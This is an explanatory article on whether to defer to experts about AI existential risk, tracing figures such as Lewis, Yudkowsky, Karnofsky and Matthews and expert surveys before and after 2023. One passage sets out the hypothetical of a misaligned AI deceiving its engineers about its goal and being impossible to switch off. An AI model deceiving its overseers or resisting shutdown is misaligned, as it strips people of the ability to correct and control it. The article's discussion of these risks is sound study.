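# Epistemic modesty and immodesty in beliefs about AI risk, before and after 2023

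## What it means to be modest or immodest about AI risk

Epistemic modesty means basing one's beliefs on the balance of expert and peer opinion rather than on one's own reading of the arguments. Immodesty means trusting one's own assessment even when relevant experts disagree with it. Philosophers study the choice between them as the problem of peer disagreement. The choice matters for whether artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity because nobody can settle that question by experiment in advance. Anyone who wants an opinion has to weigh arguments about machines that nobody has built yet, or else decide whose opinion to adopt. Before 2023, people mostly cited modesty as a reason to dismiss the risk, but since the expert surveys and public warnings of that year, they have mostly cited it as a reason to take the risk seriously.

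### The two policies in their advocates' terms

Gregory Lewis defends a strong version of modesty in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He wrote the essay for effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways to help others, and for the neighbouring "rationalist" community, both of which he thought far too sure of themselves. He argues that in nearly all cases, people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one epistemic peer, meaning someone equally well placed to judge the question, and less weight than that of someone better placed. He compares a layperson's judgement to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, since someone who can read the clock learns nothing more from the sundial. He recommends finding the plausible group of experts on a question and believing what they converge on, however persuasive one's own arguments seem. If they do not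 converge, one should have little confidence in any answer. Lewis grants that experts are sometimes wrong and mavericks sometimes right, but he thinks that mavericks are wrong more often and that few people can tell in advance which kind of maverick they are.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small AI safety nonprofit, published the opposing case that same autumn in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. Its opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), asks how hard a society tries to get a given answer right. Thousands of well-paid people profit from correcting errors in the short-term prices of large stocks, so he defers completely to those prices. The governors of the Bank of Japan earn no bonus when the Japanese economy grows, and nobody outside the bank can correct their mistakes, so he felt free to side with the economists who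 thought it was creating too little money. He does not accept the label "immodest", and in a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World* (2017), he describes his alternative as deciding case by case whether to trust oneself over some part of society, checking the results whenever possible, and building skill. He expects a person to improve substantially on civilisation's knowledge perhaps twice in a lifetime, if at all. Far more often the task is to pick a side in an existing dispute between experts, which he compares to guessing who will win a fifty-kilometre race rather than winning it oneself. He also reports some of his own failures, including a $25 bet that physicists would not find the Higgs boson.

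Lewis and Yudkowsky agree about stock prices. Lewis opens with an imaginary mother who plans to bet against Google's shares, and Yudkowsky would presumably give her the same advice as Lewis. They disagree about who may decide that a group of experts has failed. Lewis would have anyone who spots a plausible bias in a profession ask themselves, "How are you better?", because amateurs may share the bias and the professionals still know more. Even if the whole profession is useless on the point, he argues, thoughtful outsiders who have studied it may be a better group to follow than oneself. Yudkowsky lets people decide using their own judgement, provided they track how often they are right.

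Deference to experts is a matter of degree. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, and deference means adopting, wholly or partly, the credence of another person or group. Hardly anyone refuses to defer at all. For example, someone who thinks bin collection is on Thursday has some reason to doubt it if every neighbour's bins are out on Tuesday. Hal Finney, a software developer whom Yudkowsky quotes, was near the other extreme. On most issues, he thought the average opinion of humanity was a better guide than his own judgement.

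### One person, two credences

Lewis gives the example of two people trying to identify a tree. Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges and have told each other every consideration they can think of, yet Adam gives a probability of 0.8 that the tree is an oak and Beatrice gives 0.4. An outsider, Oliver, knows nothing about the tree but knows that the two are equally reliable. His best estimate is 0.6, halfway between theirs. Over ten thousand such trees, taking the midpoint would give him less error than always leaning towards Adam or always towards Beatrice. Adam knows everything Oliver knows about the pair's reliability, so he should say 0.6 as well. Adam would be counting his evidence twice if he moved back up from 0.6 because he had seen the leaves, since his original 0.8 already took them into account.

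The gain from averaging grows with the number of judges. If people's errors scatter independently around the truth, the typical error of the average is the typical error of one guess divided by the square root of the number of guesses. Ten guessers cut it to about a third, and a hundred cut it to a tenth. The gain shrinks when people have got their opinions from one another, as Lewis concedes. He also admits that plain averaging only approximates the right rule, whatever that is. *Epistemic modesty*, a blog post from November 2017, challenges plain averaging on the grounds that if a single equal who says 20 per cent can pull someone who believes 80 per cent down to 50, then the opinions of billions of other people ought to overwhelm anyone's own, and no rational person could ever reject a consensus. Modest people therefore agree more readily on which way to move their estimates than on how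 far.

Adam's own-view credence, the probability he would give from the arguments alone, is 0.8. His all-things-considered credence, the probability he holds after also counting what others think, is 0.6. Lewis recommends that people usually report their own-view credence, so that others don't count the same opinion more than once. Suppose Beatrice has moved from 0.4 to 0.6 after hearing Adam's view, and announces only the 0.6. Charlie, whose own view is 0.4, averages Adam's 0.8, Beatrice's 0.6 and his own 0.4, and arrives at 0.6. If Beatrice had announced 0.4, he would have arrived at about 0.53. Charlie has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times, because Beatrice's 0.6 already includes it. In a large community, the same mistake can build a consensus that few members would support on their own reading of the evidence.

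The advice is the opposite for decisions, which should rest on the most accurate number available. If Lewis is right about averaging, that number is the 0.6. He approvingly quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks that an economist should look for the truth independently of the consensus model but, if given a dictator's powers, should carry out the policy that the consensus favours. Research is a partial exception, because nobody would find new evidence if everyone simply deferred. Lewis is therefore happy for a scientist to spend years on an idea that she expects, all things considered, to fail.

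People in the AI debate give both kinds of number, usually without saying which they mean. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for work on the technique behind modern AI, gave one of each in 2024. In a question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, he said his own estimate of the existential threat was above 50 per cent, then gave 10 to 20 per cent as a figure that accounted for the opinions of everybody he knew. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, quotes only the higher figure. Its readers could easily take that for the number Hinton would act on.

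### What the beliefs are about

AI existential risk is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. Counting loss of control as well as extinction makes a large difference to the estimates. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard way of training AI systems from human feedback, put a 20 per cent chance on most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He put a 46 per cent chance on humanity having irreversibly spoiled its future in the same ten years. *If Anyone Builds It* reproduces both figures.

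Much of the worry concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Training from human feedback requires people to judge what a system does. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, warned in 2023 that people will not be able to reliably judge systems much smarter than themselves.

A modest person's credence about AI risk may depend on which of two groups of experts they follow. Machine-learning researchers publish research on how to build AI systems, whether or not they study the risks. Safety researchers work on understanding or reducing the risks from advanced AI. Some people, such as Christiano, belong to both groups, but most machine-learning researchers are not safety researchers.

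The experts may also be answering different questions, because people who argue about AI risk often treat three claims as one. The progress claim is that AI will become extremely capable within decades. The serious-risk claim is that AI existential risk is large enough to deserve major attention, which people commonly take to mean a few per cent or more. The likely-doom claim is that building superhuman AI with present methods will probably cause catastrophe. The progress claim does not by itself imply any danger, and the serious-risk claim does not imply that doom is likely. For example, someone might think that superhuman AI has a 50 per cent chance of being built and, if built, a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. That person puts the overall risk at 5 per cent, which is enough to accept the serious-risk claim while still thinking that things will probably go well.

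Confusion between the claims can change the answers people give. A reader of the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, complained that its account of the arguments for existential risk did not separate "possible" from "likely". The reader had been answering whether catastrophe was likely and often said no, although the argument from expert opinion concerned a 5 per cent risk. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, responding to Dylan Matthews's essay *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), considered the progress claim by itself. The commenter admitted to having once thought a forecast of human-level AI by 2047 ludicrously optimistic, and conceded that the safety community had been right about progress. The commenter added that whether that community had done much to change the risk was "a different debate".

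A person can also be modest about one claim and immodest about another. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the likely-doom claim in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website they list prominent researchers' estimates, several at or near 20 per cent, and say that even 5 per cent would be cause for extreme alarm. They add that none of these numbers need be close to reality. A reader might accept the serious-risk claim because so many researchers do, then be convinced by the book that doom is likely, even though many of those researchers put it well below even odds. That reader is modest about the serious-risk claim and immodest about the likely-doom claim.

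### How modesty changed sides

A modest person's beliefs about AI depend on what the experts think, or at least on what they have said publicly. Matthews is a useful example because he has described his own reasoning both before and after 2023. In 2015, as a journalist, he attended an effective altruism conference and came away afraid that speculation about AI was distracting a movement that could do great good for poor people and for animals. His worry came partly from a distaste for futurism, but a big part of it came from modesty. He thought that if the danger were real, mainstream computer scientists would be putting out joint statements, as climate scientists do, and insurers and banks would be preparing for a shock.

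They were doing neither in 2015, but in May 2023 hundreds of AI experts signed such a statement. Matthews now says that he was obviously wrong to dismiss the technology, and that he trusts the people who predicted it early much more than he used to. He is still modest, in that he defers a good deal to others, though now to a different group.

People who appeal to experts now usually do so to support concern about AI risk, not to dismiss it. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey to counter the suspicion that AI companies invented the danger. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, and over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A modest reader can conclude from that result that the risk is serious,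 but not that doom is likely. Alexander also notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and now runs an AI company, is not worried. LeCun is an expert himself, but Lewis asks experts to give weight to their colleagues' views too, so by Lewis's standard LeCun is immodest if the survey represents the right colleagues.

Deference did not always lead to doubt before 2023, either. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, the political writer Matthew Yglesias (2026) dates his interest in AI safety to 2021, when the journalist Kelsey Piper made the case for it on his podcast. Soon afterwards he talked with Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist whose judgement he had long taken very seriously. Yglesias seems to have been at least partly modest, but the people he listened to were unusual.

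| | Before 2023 | Since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | Mostly towards doubt: Matthews in 2015, following mainstream scientists and institutions. Sometimes towards concern: Yglesias from 2021, following people he trusted | Mostly towards concern: readers who follow the survey majority that Alexander cites; Matthews, following those who predicted powerful AI early |
| Immodest | Towards concern: Yudkowsky, who thought alignment worth working on when few academics did | Towards doubt: LeCun, against the survey majority. Towards likely doom: Yudkowsky and Soares, against the lower estimates that If Anyone Builds It lists |

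## The modest case for setting AI extinction risk aside before 2023

Like Matthews, the writer Ramez Naam drew comfort from the apparent calm of computer scientists. The best-known people warning about AI in 2015 were the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft. That May, in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), Naam pointed out that as far as he knew none of the three was an AI researcher or had worked substantially with AI. He then quoted several AI researchers who were sceptical of the risk. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the popular fear was wrong because it "equates intelligence with autonomy". Michael Littman of Brown University called predictions of computers suddenly turning on people "simply not realistic", as Polhemus (2015) reported on the computer science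 department's blog.

### The argument at full strength

The argument, reconstructed from what its holders said, is that the people who build AI systems know better than anyone what those systems can do and where the research is heading, and they do not seem worried. The people who are worried are few, and most come from other fields. An outsider may not be able to find the flaw in their reasoning, but specialists who ignore a persuasive argument can usually see a flaw that outsiders cannot. A modest person should therefore give the idea little weight, however good it sounds.

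The modest case rests mostly on the step about unseen flaws, and Holden Karnofsky has described relying on it. In 2007, the year he co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, he met supporters of the Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organisation was then called. He recalls in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) that he accepted much of what they told him. Extremely powerful AI seemed possible, and he saw no particular reason to assume that it would share human values. But he felt unqualified to judge whether the Institute's ideas were important, and few people with relevant expertise had endorsed them, which he took as the most important fact about the Institute. He assumed that the best-qualified people would have strong counterarguments if he found them. His all-things-considered credence was therefore lower than his own-view credence, as Lewis would recommend in that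 position.

The claim that the worriers were outsiders was largely true of the earliest ones. *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*, a December 2015 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the first people concerned as more often mathematicians, philosophers or interdisciplinary researchers than computer scientists. Its author had been studying genetics and economics. The famous names were also not fully independent of one another. Musk and Gates had both endorsed *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, as the bioethics site BioEdge noted, so anyone who treated the three men's opinions as separate may have been counting Bostrom's more than once.

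### Matthews at the Google conference

Matthews published his worries in Vox in August 2015, in *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity*. People at the conference had told him that even a "very, very, very small" chance of reducing AI risk mattered more than global poverty, because 10^52 people might live in the future. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball 2021) reproduces the exchange, along with Matthews's reply that the same logic could defend just about anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's Mugging, after an imaginary mugger who promises an astronomically large reward in exchange for your wallet. If any probability above zero counts, a large enough promised reward always outweighs the loss of the wallet, however unlikely the mugger is to deliver.

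The mugging objection and the appeal to experts support each other. If the experts' indifference has already brought the probability of an AI catastrophe close to zero, only enormous stakes can justify working on the risk, and the mugging objection rules out arguing from enormous stakes alone. If the probability is a few per cent, the case for that work does not need such an argument. Ryan Carey made roughly this reply in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*. Matthews had written that nobody could tell whether an effort to reduce the risk had a 10^-15 or a 10^-50 chance of success. Carey answered that being unsure whether AI is possible or dangerous is no reason to choose numbers that small. He also quoted a comparison with volunteering for an American presidential campaign, which nobody calls a mugging even though the chance of swinging the result is between one in 100,000 and one in ten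 million.

Carey listed the article's main points as the mugging, the danger that safety research would speed up AI, and the suspicion that computer scientists were flattering themselves by deciding that computer science would save the world. He did not list an appeal to expert opinion. Matthews described the modest part of his reasoning in 2026, from memory. Carey complained that critics dismissed people who worried about AI as uninformed if they were not computer scientists and as self-serving if they were. Both charges might be fair, but a modest person who accepts both has no experts left to follow. In that situation, Lewis recommends having little confidence in any answer, including the answer that there is no danger.

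Matthews remembers being reassured by the lack of joint statements and of preparations by insurers, but by August 2015 there was already a joint statement of sorts, an open letter that followed an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico early that year. Karnofsky, who supported the cause by then, thought the letter's wording was too broad to count as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. Stuart Russell, an eminent computer scientist at Berkeley, sat on the main panel at the Google conference. Matthews was right that the field had issued nothing like the statements of climate scientists. The insurers' inaction was weaker evidence, at least about extinction, because insurers have no reason to hold reserves against an event that would leave nobody to make a claim.

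### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, a sceptic, had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In an early 2015 interview, *The case against killer robots*, he said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people might colonise Mars in a few hundred years, and overcrowding there might kill many of them, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

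Ng gave a technical reason for thinking that human-level AI was far off. Translation systems had processed far more Chinese and English text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people did. He concluded that humans must learn by a very different method, which nobody had yet found. When the interviewer asked whether he foresaw sentient AI in 40 years, he did not give a date. Later he guessed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. He repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he again allowed that robots might one day be intelligent enough to worry about.

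In making the comparison, Ng concedes that the problem could one day be deadly and denies only that anyone can usefully work on it now. His argument depends on the problem being centuries away. If his colleagues expected human-level AI within a few decades, a modest person had a reason to set Ng's estimate aside, however distinguished he was.

### What the experts said when someone asked them

Many AI researchers expected human-level AI within decades. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed them for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. In Scott Alexander's summary, the respondents on average gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Only 31 per cent of those invited replied, compared with 64 per cent at one conference devoted to human-level AI. Delegates at that conference also tended to predict earlier dates, so enthusiasts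 probably made the average date earlier. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that worrying about AI risk is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Müller and Bostrom also asked whether the effects of human-level AI would be good or bad. In one group, the hundred most-cited AI researchers, more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that it would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. "On balance bad" includes outcomes far short of extinction, so the answers do not establish the serious-risk claim, but they do count against the idea that leading researchers saw nothing to worry about. In 2016 AI Impacts asked a similar question in a larger survey, and the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

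Etzioni distrusted Bostrom's numbers and ran a poll of his own. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are researchers with long records of important work. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records the 80 replies:

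| Expected arrival of superintelligence | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Never | 25% |
| Over 25 years away | 67.5% |
| Between 10 and 25 years away | 7.5% |
| Within a decade | 0% |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. By that definition, 92.5 per cent of the fellows did not expect superintelligence in the foreseeable future, and he wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not think superintelligence was a threat to humanity.

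Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that November with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had taken part in the poll himself and had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the field's most prominent worriers as evidence that experts were unworried. Bostrom also expected later dates than the typical researcher in his own survey. Dafoe and Russell added that by the same reasoning people could ignore climate change, and that Etzioni could equally have announced that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an insult to Bostrom and called his data unique, but he did not address the objection that he had never asked about a threat.

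Dafoe and Russell were right about what the poll measured. It bears on the progress claim, and the fellows who answered "never" did reject a strong version of that claim. But the poll didn't measure how dangerous the other fellows thought superintelligence would be. "More than 25 years" is also a very wide category, which includes both someone expecting superintelligence in 2045 and someone who agreed with Ng.

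### Alexander's list

Alexander had answered Naam more than a year earlier, in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015). He recalled that in about 2007 people told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in the danger. Once Hawking, Gates and Musk had spoken up, people told him that real experts still did not believe in it. He therefore listed ten living AI researchers with strong credentials, plus Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good. The list included Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Legg expected the risks to become practically important once AI passed human level, which he thought would happen in the mid-2020s. The list also included Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error) and expected that advanced AIs "will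 not be under our control".

The list disproves the claim that no real expert was worried, but it cannot show how common worry was. Alexander included anyone who had strongly stated a belief in extreme risk or in an approaching "singularity", meaning runaway technological progress driven by AI. Some of the people he named fit only the second description well, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who looked forward to machines replacing humanity as its heirs. Another researcher on the list, David McAllester, had written that most academics in computer science "dismiss any talk of real success in artificial intelligence", which suggests that the list was not typical of the field. Grace (2017) explains in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that quotations from big names show that concern is no longer a fringe view, but do not show how many other big names there are or which opinions get published.

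Alexander also examined the views of people whom journalists quoted as sceptics. Yann LeCun thought an AI uprising very unlikely and very far off, but said that "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures". Eric Horvitz of Microsoft thought that even a small chance of some of the scenarios justified investing time and effort. Alexander concluded that sceptics and believers mainly disagreed about when to start preparing. That underplays the difference between someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely and someone who expects it by default. But a reader in 2015 who cited LeCun as a reason to ignore the subject was misreading him, since he thought it needed attention despite the low risk.

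### Karnofsky looks for the counterarguments

None of this settles whether the experts had a good reason for their lack of interest. Karnofsky spent several years trying to find out. In 2010 he wrote on the GiveWell blog that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off discussion of them. But for a long time he gave his own view of the Singularity Institute's case very little weight, because he thought others were better placed to judge it.

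By May 2012, after many conversations with the Institute's supporters and with technically trained friends, Karnofsky trusted his objections enough to publish them in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He complained that the Institute lacked impressive endorsements, and he made three arguments of his own. He thought that an all-powerful AI built to pursue a supposedly "Friendly" goal would end in disaster more than 90 per cent of the time, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the theory behind it. He also thought that the Institute's scenario required too many specific things to happen, and that the Institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps scores routes and displays the best one for the user to accept or reject, whereas an agent would carry out the highest-scoring action itself. Karnofsky expected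 advanced AI to work like Google Maps by default, and so to be much safer. He guessed that computer scientists had some such argument in mind and were not bothering to make it.

Karnofsky was able to check that guess after moving to San Francisco in 2013, when he met more people who worked in AI. His impression was that most of their colleagues were uninterested in the problem, or reluctant to discuss it for fear of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. Then Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which Karnofsky thought made much the same case as the Institute had. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it, but it got a great deal of favourable attention, and friends told him that many of its points were new to their colleagues. He saw no AI researcher use the tool argument against it.

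By early 2015 Karnofsky had decided that the counterarguments he had been deferring to did not exist. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) now attributes the silence to the fact that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. The problem mixed technical and social questions, had no bearing on anything people needed to fix soon, and belonged to no particular branch of computer science. In 2016 he made these risks a major priority for the Open Philanthropy Project, the grant-making organisation he helped lead.

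His evidence was informal, since much of it came from friends' reports about their colleagues. He also relied on his own judgement more than a strict follower of Lewis would. He had read the researchers' criticisms of Bostrom and found them unconvincing, and he had learned enough about new AI techniques to think that agents might be easier to build than tools. Still, he had predicted what the experts would say and then found that they did not say it. Few others who appealed to the experts' silence before 2023 described trying anything similar.

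### Rejection, inattention and distance

People who said that experts were unworried conflated three attitudes. Littman rejected the idea of machines turning on people. The researchers Karnofsky heard about had mostly not thought about it. Ng thought it was too far away to work on. All three lead to the same public silence, but a modest person should respond to each differently.

Lewis's essay never mentions AI, but its most relevant point is the distinction between an error of expertise and an absence of expertise, where the experts have never studied the question. Public health specialists, for example, know a great deal about smoking and much less about nicotine. Lewis also says that someone with an argument the experts have not seen should estimate what the experts would think after hearing it, discount that estimate for personal bias, and then publish the argument to see whether it changes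 anyone's mind. The publication of *Superintelligence* was such a test, and it made at least some researchers more concerned.

Modesty does justify deferring to experts who have examined an argument and rejected it. In 2015 that was a reason to lower one's credence in AI existential risk, but only by as much as the sceptics' share of informed opinion justified, since Russell and Legg had examined the argument too. It was also hard to tell who had examined it. One expert Naam quoted was reassured that smart computers would not create their own goals. Alexander replied that this was the problem Bostrom had described, because a machine could do great harm pursuing a goal people had given it. But an outsider who dismisses every sceptic for not having read the arguments is making the kind of excuse Lewis warns about.

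A modest person has almost nothing to follow when experts have not considered a question, because those experts have no credence to adopt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person starts with a 10 per cent credence that the danger is real, and thinks that experts would stay quiet 90 per cent of the time if it were not. If the experts have studied the question and would stay quiet only 10 per cent of the time if the danger were real, their silence lowers the person's credence to about 1 per cent. If they have barely looked, and would stay quiet 80 per cent of the time even if the danger were real, their silence lowers it only to about 9 per cent. Karnofsky moved from something like the first assumption to something like the second.

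AI researchers are reasonable people to follow on how soon human-level AI might arrive, though a modest person would follow the spread of their estimates and not Ng's alone. Those estimates are relevant to the progress claim, but they do not show that the technology will be safe when it comes. Machine-learning researchers also have no special knowledge of whether society should start preparing for a danger 30 years away. A modest reader of the surveys in 2016 had good reason to doubt that superintelligence was close or that doom was likely, but not to treat the risk as negligible.

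## The case for believing in AI risk without expert agreement

By 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky had worked on alignment for more than a decade at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) without waiting for AI researchers to agree with him. That autumn he published several pieces arguing that other people should not wait either. His case has four premises. First, machine-learning researchers earn money and reputation by building systems, not by forecasting their eventual effects on the world, so their calm is weak evidence of safety. Second, no event will make it socially safe for all of them to be alarmed at once. Third, outsiders can examine the arguments directly. Fourth, waiting for agreement may use up the time needed to act.

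### Who gains from being right

Yudkowsky had judged the Bank of Japan by asking who would gain from correcting its mistakes. In *Hero Licensing*, Yudkowsky (2017) similarly asks which funder would earn less if AI alignment were important and nobody worked on it. He thinks none would, so nobody should be surprised that alignment is neglected.

A field can neglect a problem even if some of its members care about it. In *Book Review* (2017), on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander quotes Yudkowsky's model of how this happens. In the model, academics take on any project that should yield at least two citations per day of work, and funders back any project that brings them enough prestige. So nobody does research that would save many lives but earn few citations and little prestige. An altruistic researcher cannot find a funder for it, and an altruistic funder cannot find a qualified researcher.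 In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, Yudkowsky recalls that before 2015 plenty of effort went into making AI more capable and almost none into alignment, as one would expect from the model.

Researchers also get little practice at forecasting their field. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky examines why heads of AI laboratories thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, was decades away. They wrote that they did not know how to build it, that even current results took gruelling work, and that their systems still lacked common sense. Yudkowsky replies that companies pay researchers to do whatever is hard at the time, so the work will feel hard until AGI is built. Yet he reckoned that in 2017 one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years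 earlier.

Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking them. The other named a score of 80 to 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to interpret. The best recent result was between 50 and 60 per cent, and within months a paper reported about 70 per cent. Yudkowsky concluded that confident talk of distant AGI rested on no model of progress. One panel is weak evidence for this, especially since the account comes from a critic, and careful people may hesitate to call something impossible in public.

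The 2016 AI Impacts survey supports Yudkowsky better. Researchers' combined forecast gave even odds that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. When a random subset was asked about every task instead, the answer was 44 years. That makes little sense, because machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Yudkowsky blames social pressure to give the respectable answer. A commenter on his essay offered a more mundane explanation: the researchers asked about occupations had first given dates for several particular jobs, and may have pushed the last date back to stay consistent. Either way, the answers depended heavily on how the question was asked.

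Bad incentives and poor forecasting make researchers' opinions less informative without making those opinions wrong. This also applies to researchers who expected AGI soon.

### No fire alarm

A researcher who does become worried still has to decide whether to show it. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75 per cent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. As Yudkowsky interprets the experiment, people held back because they were afraid of looking foolish, and each took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. A fire alarm lets people leave without embarrassment, because everyone knows that everyone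 else has heard it. It does this even though most alarms are false, which makes an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door.

He predicted that nothing would do the same for AGI. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned partly that AI had advanced and partly that chess was easier to automate than they had thought. Sceptics can always say that a task turned out to be easy, and they will often be partly right, because machines tend to master first the impressive tasks whose difficulty people most overestimated. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, a later explainer, notes that AI has since reached several milestones that people had proposed as alarms, including the Turing test, without general agreement that AGI was imminent.

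Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but he oversaw the first one in 1942. Yudkowsky picked both examples with hindsight and doesn't count the inventions that did take fifty years, though he admits that many people who said "fifty years" were right. He argues that not knowing how to build something feels the same whether it is two years away or fifty, so a confident forecast that it is far off is weak evidence that it is.

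One commenter suggested that people respond to fire alarms because schools drill them as children, and that researchers could choose a milestone in advance and practise responding to it. Yudkowsky had already doubted in his essay that any two people would choose the same milestone. The essay gave little reason to expect that hundreds of experts would sign a joint warning, as they did in 2023, but the warning did not include an estimate of how near AGI was.

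The essay is mostly about timing, and therefore about the progress claim. A reader could accept all of it and still think that AGI would be harmless. It matters to the argument about risk because it describes a reason for researchers to stay quiet whether or not the danger is real, which means an outsider can learn little from their silence.

### Checking the arguments oneself

If outsiders can infer so little from the experts' silence, they have to look at the arguments. Yudkowsky mentions one that is roughly this. Suppose engineers build a very capable AI that pursues a different goal from the one they intended. The AI would achieve its goal more easily if the engineers believed it had the intended one, so it has a reason to deceive them. If it is much cleverer than they are, they cannot count on being able to switch it off.

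A reader with no technical training can follow that but may not be able to spot any mistake in it, which is why modest people defer to experts. For example, a commenter on the fire alarm essay complained that Yudkowsky assumed AI would pass human ability very quickly. Another commenter replied that human brains did not evolve to do biochemistry or nuclear engineering, yet people can learn both, which suggests that a single general ability opens up many fields at once. The reply sounds convincing, but a layperson doesn't know what a specialist might say against it.

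Yudkowsky answers that specialists who had found a decisive flaw would have written it down. He says in *Hero Licensing* that researchers at all levels were often happy to discuss the problem in person, that the most commonly used undergraduate AI textbook covered it, and that nobody could point to papers showing it was unimportant. Holden Karnofsky had spent years looking for such counterarguments and also found none. The apparent absence of published rebuttals is a good reason to stop assuming that a hidden one exists. It is a weaker reason to accept Yudkowsky's own conclusions, since other safety researchers who knew the arguments well, such as Paul Christiano, were much less pessimistic.

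### The cost of waiting

Andrew Ng had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yudkowsky preferred to compare the situation to astronomers spotting an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, an analogy he credited to Stuart Russell. People would start thinking about the landing immediately. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who wanted to wait would need a schedule showing what to do and when, and he had never seen one for AI. He suspected that most people who said nothing useful could be done had not spent even two hours trying to think of something. He also pointed to three papers that set out problems to work on, one co-written by Christiano.

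He had seen a similar pattern among MIRI's donors. People who gave one year usually gave the next, while those who planned to give "next year" were often still planning to a year later. He expected people who put off alignment research to do the same, because after every advance in AI they would hope to understand the problem better after the next one. He suggested that anyone who felt too uncertain to act should imagine believing that AGI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving within some number of years, and then imagine that everyone else believed it too and thought it right to act. If acting then felt much easier, he argued, the person had been hesitating because of other people's views rather than uncertainty about when AGI would arrive.

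MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes Yudkowsky's warning about those who wait for certainty: "Not act until it's too late to help much, in the best case". The warning applies only if there is useful work to do early, and Yudkowsky concedes that people will understand some things about AI better later. But early work can be useful even if AGI is not close. One commenter thought AI was probably further away than Yudkowsky did, but agreed that existing research programmes probably already included work relevant to safety.

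### Permission to try

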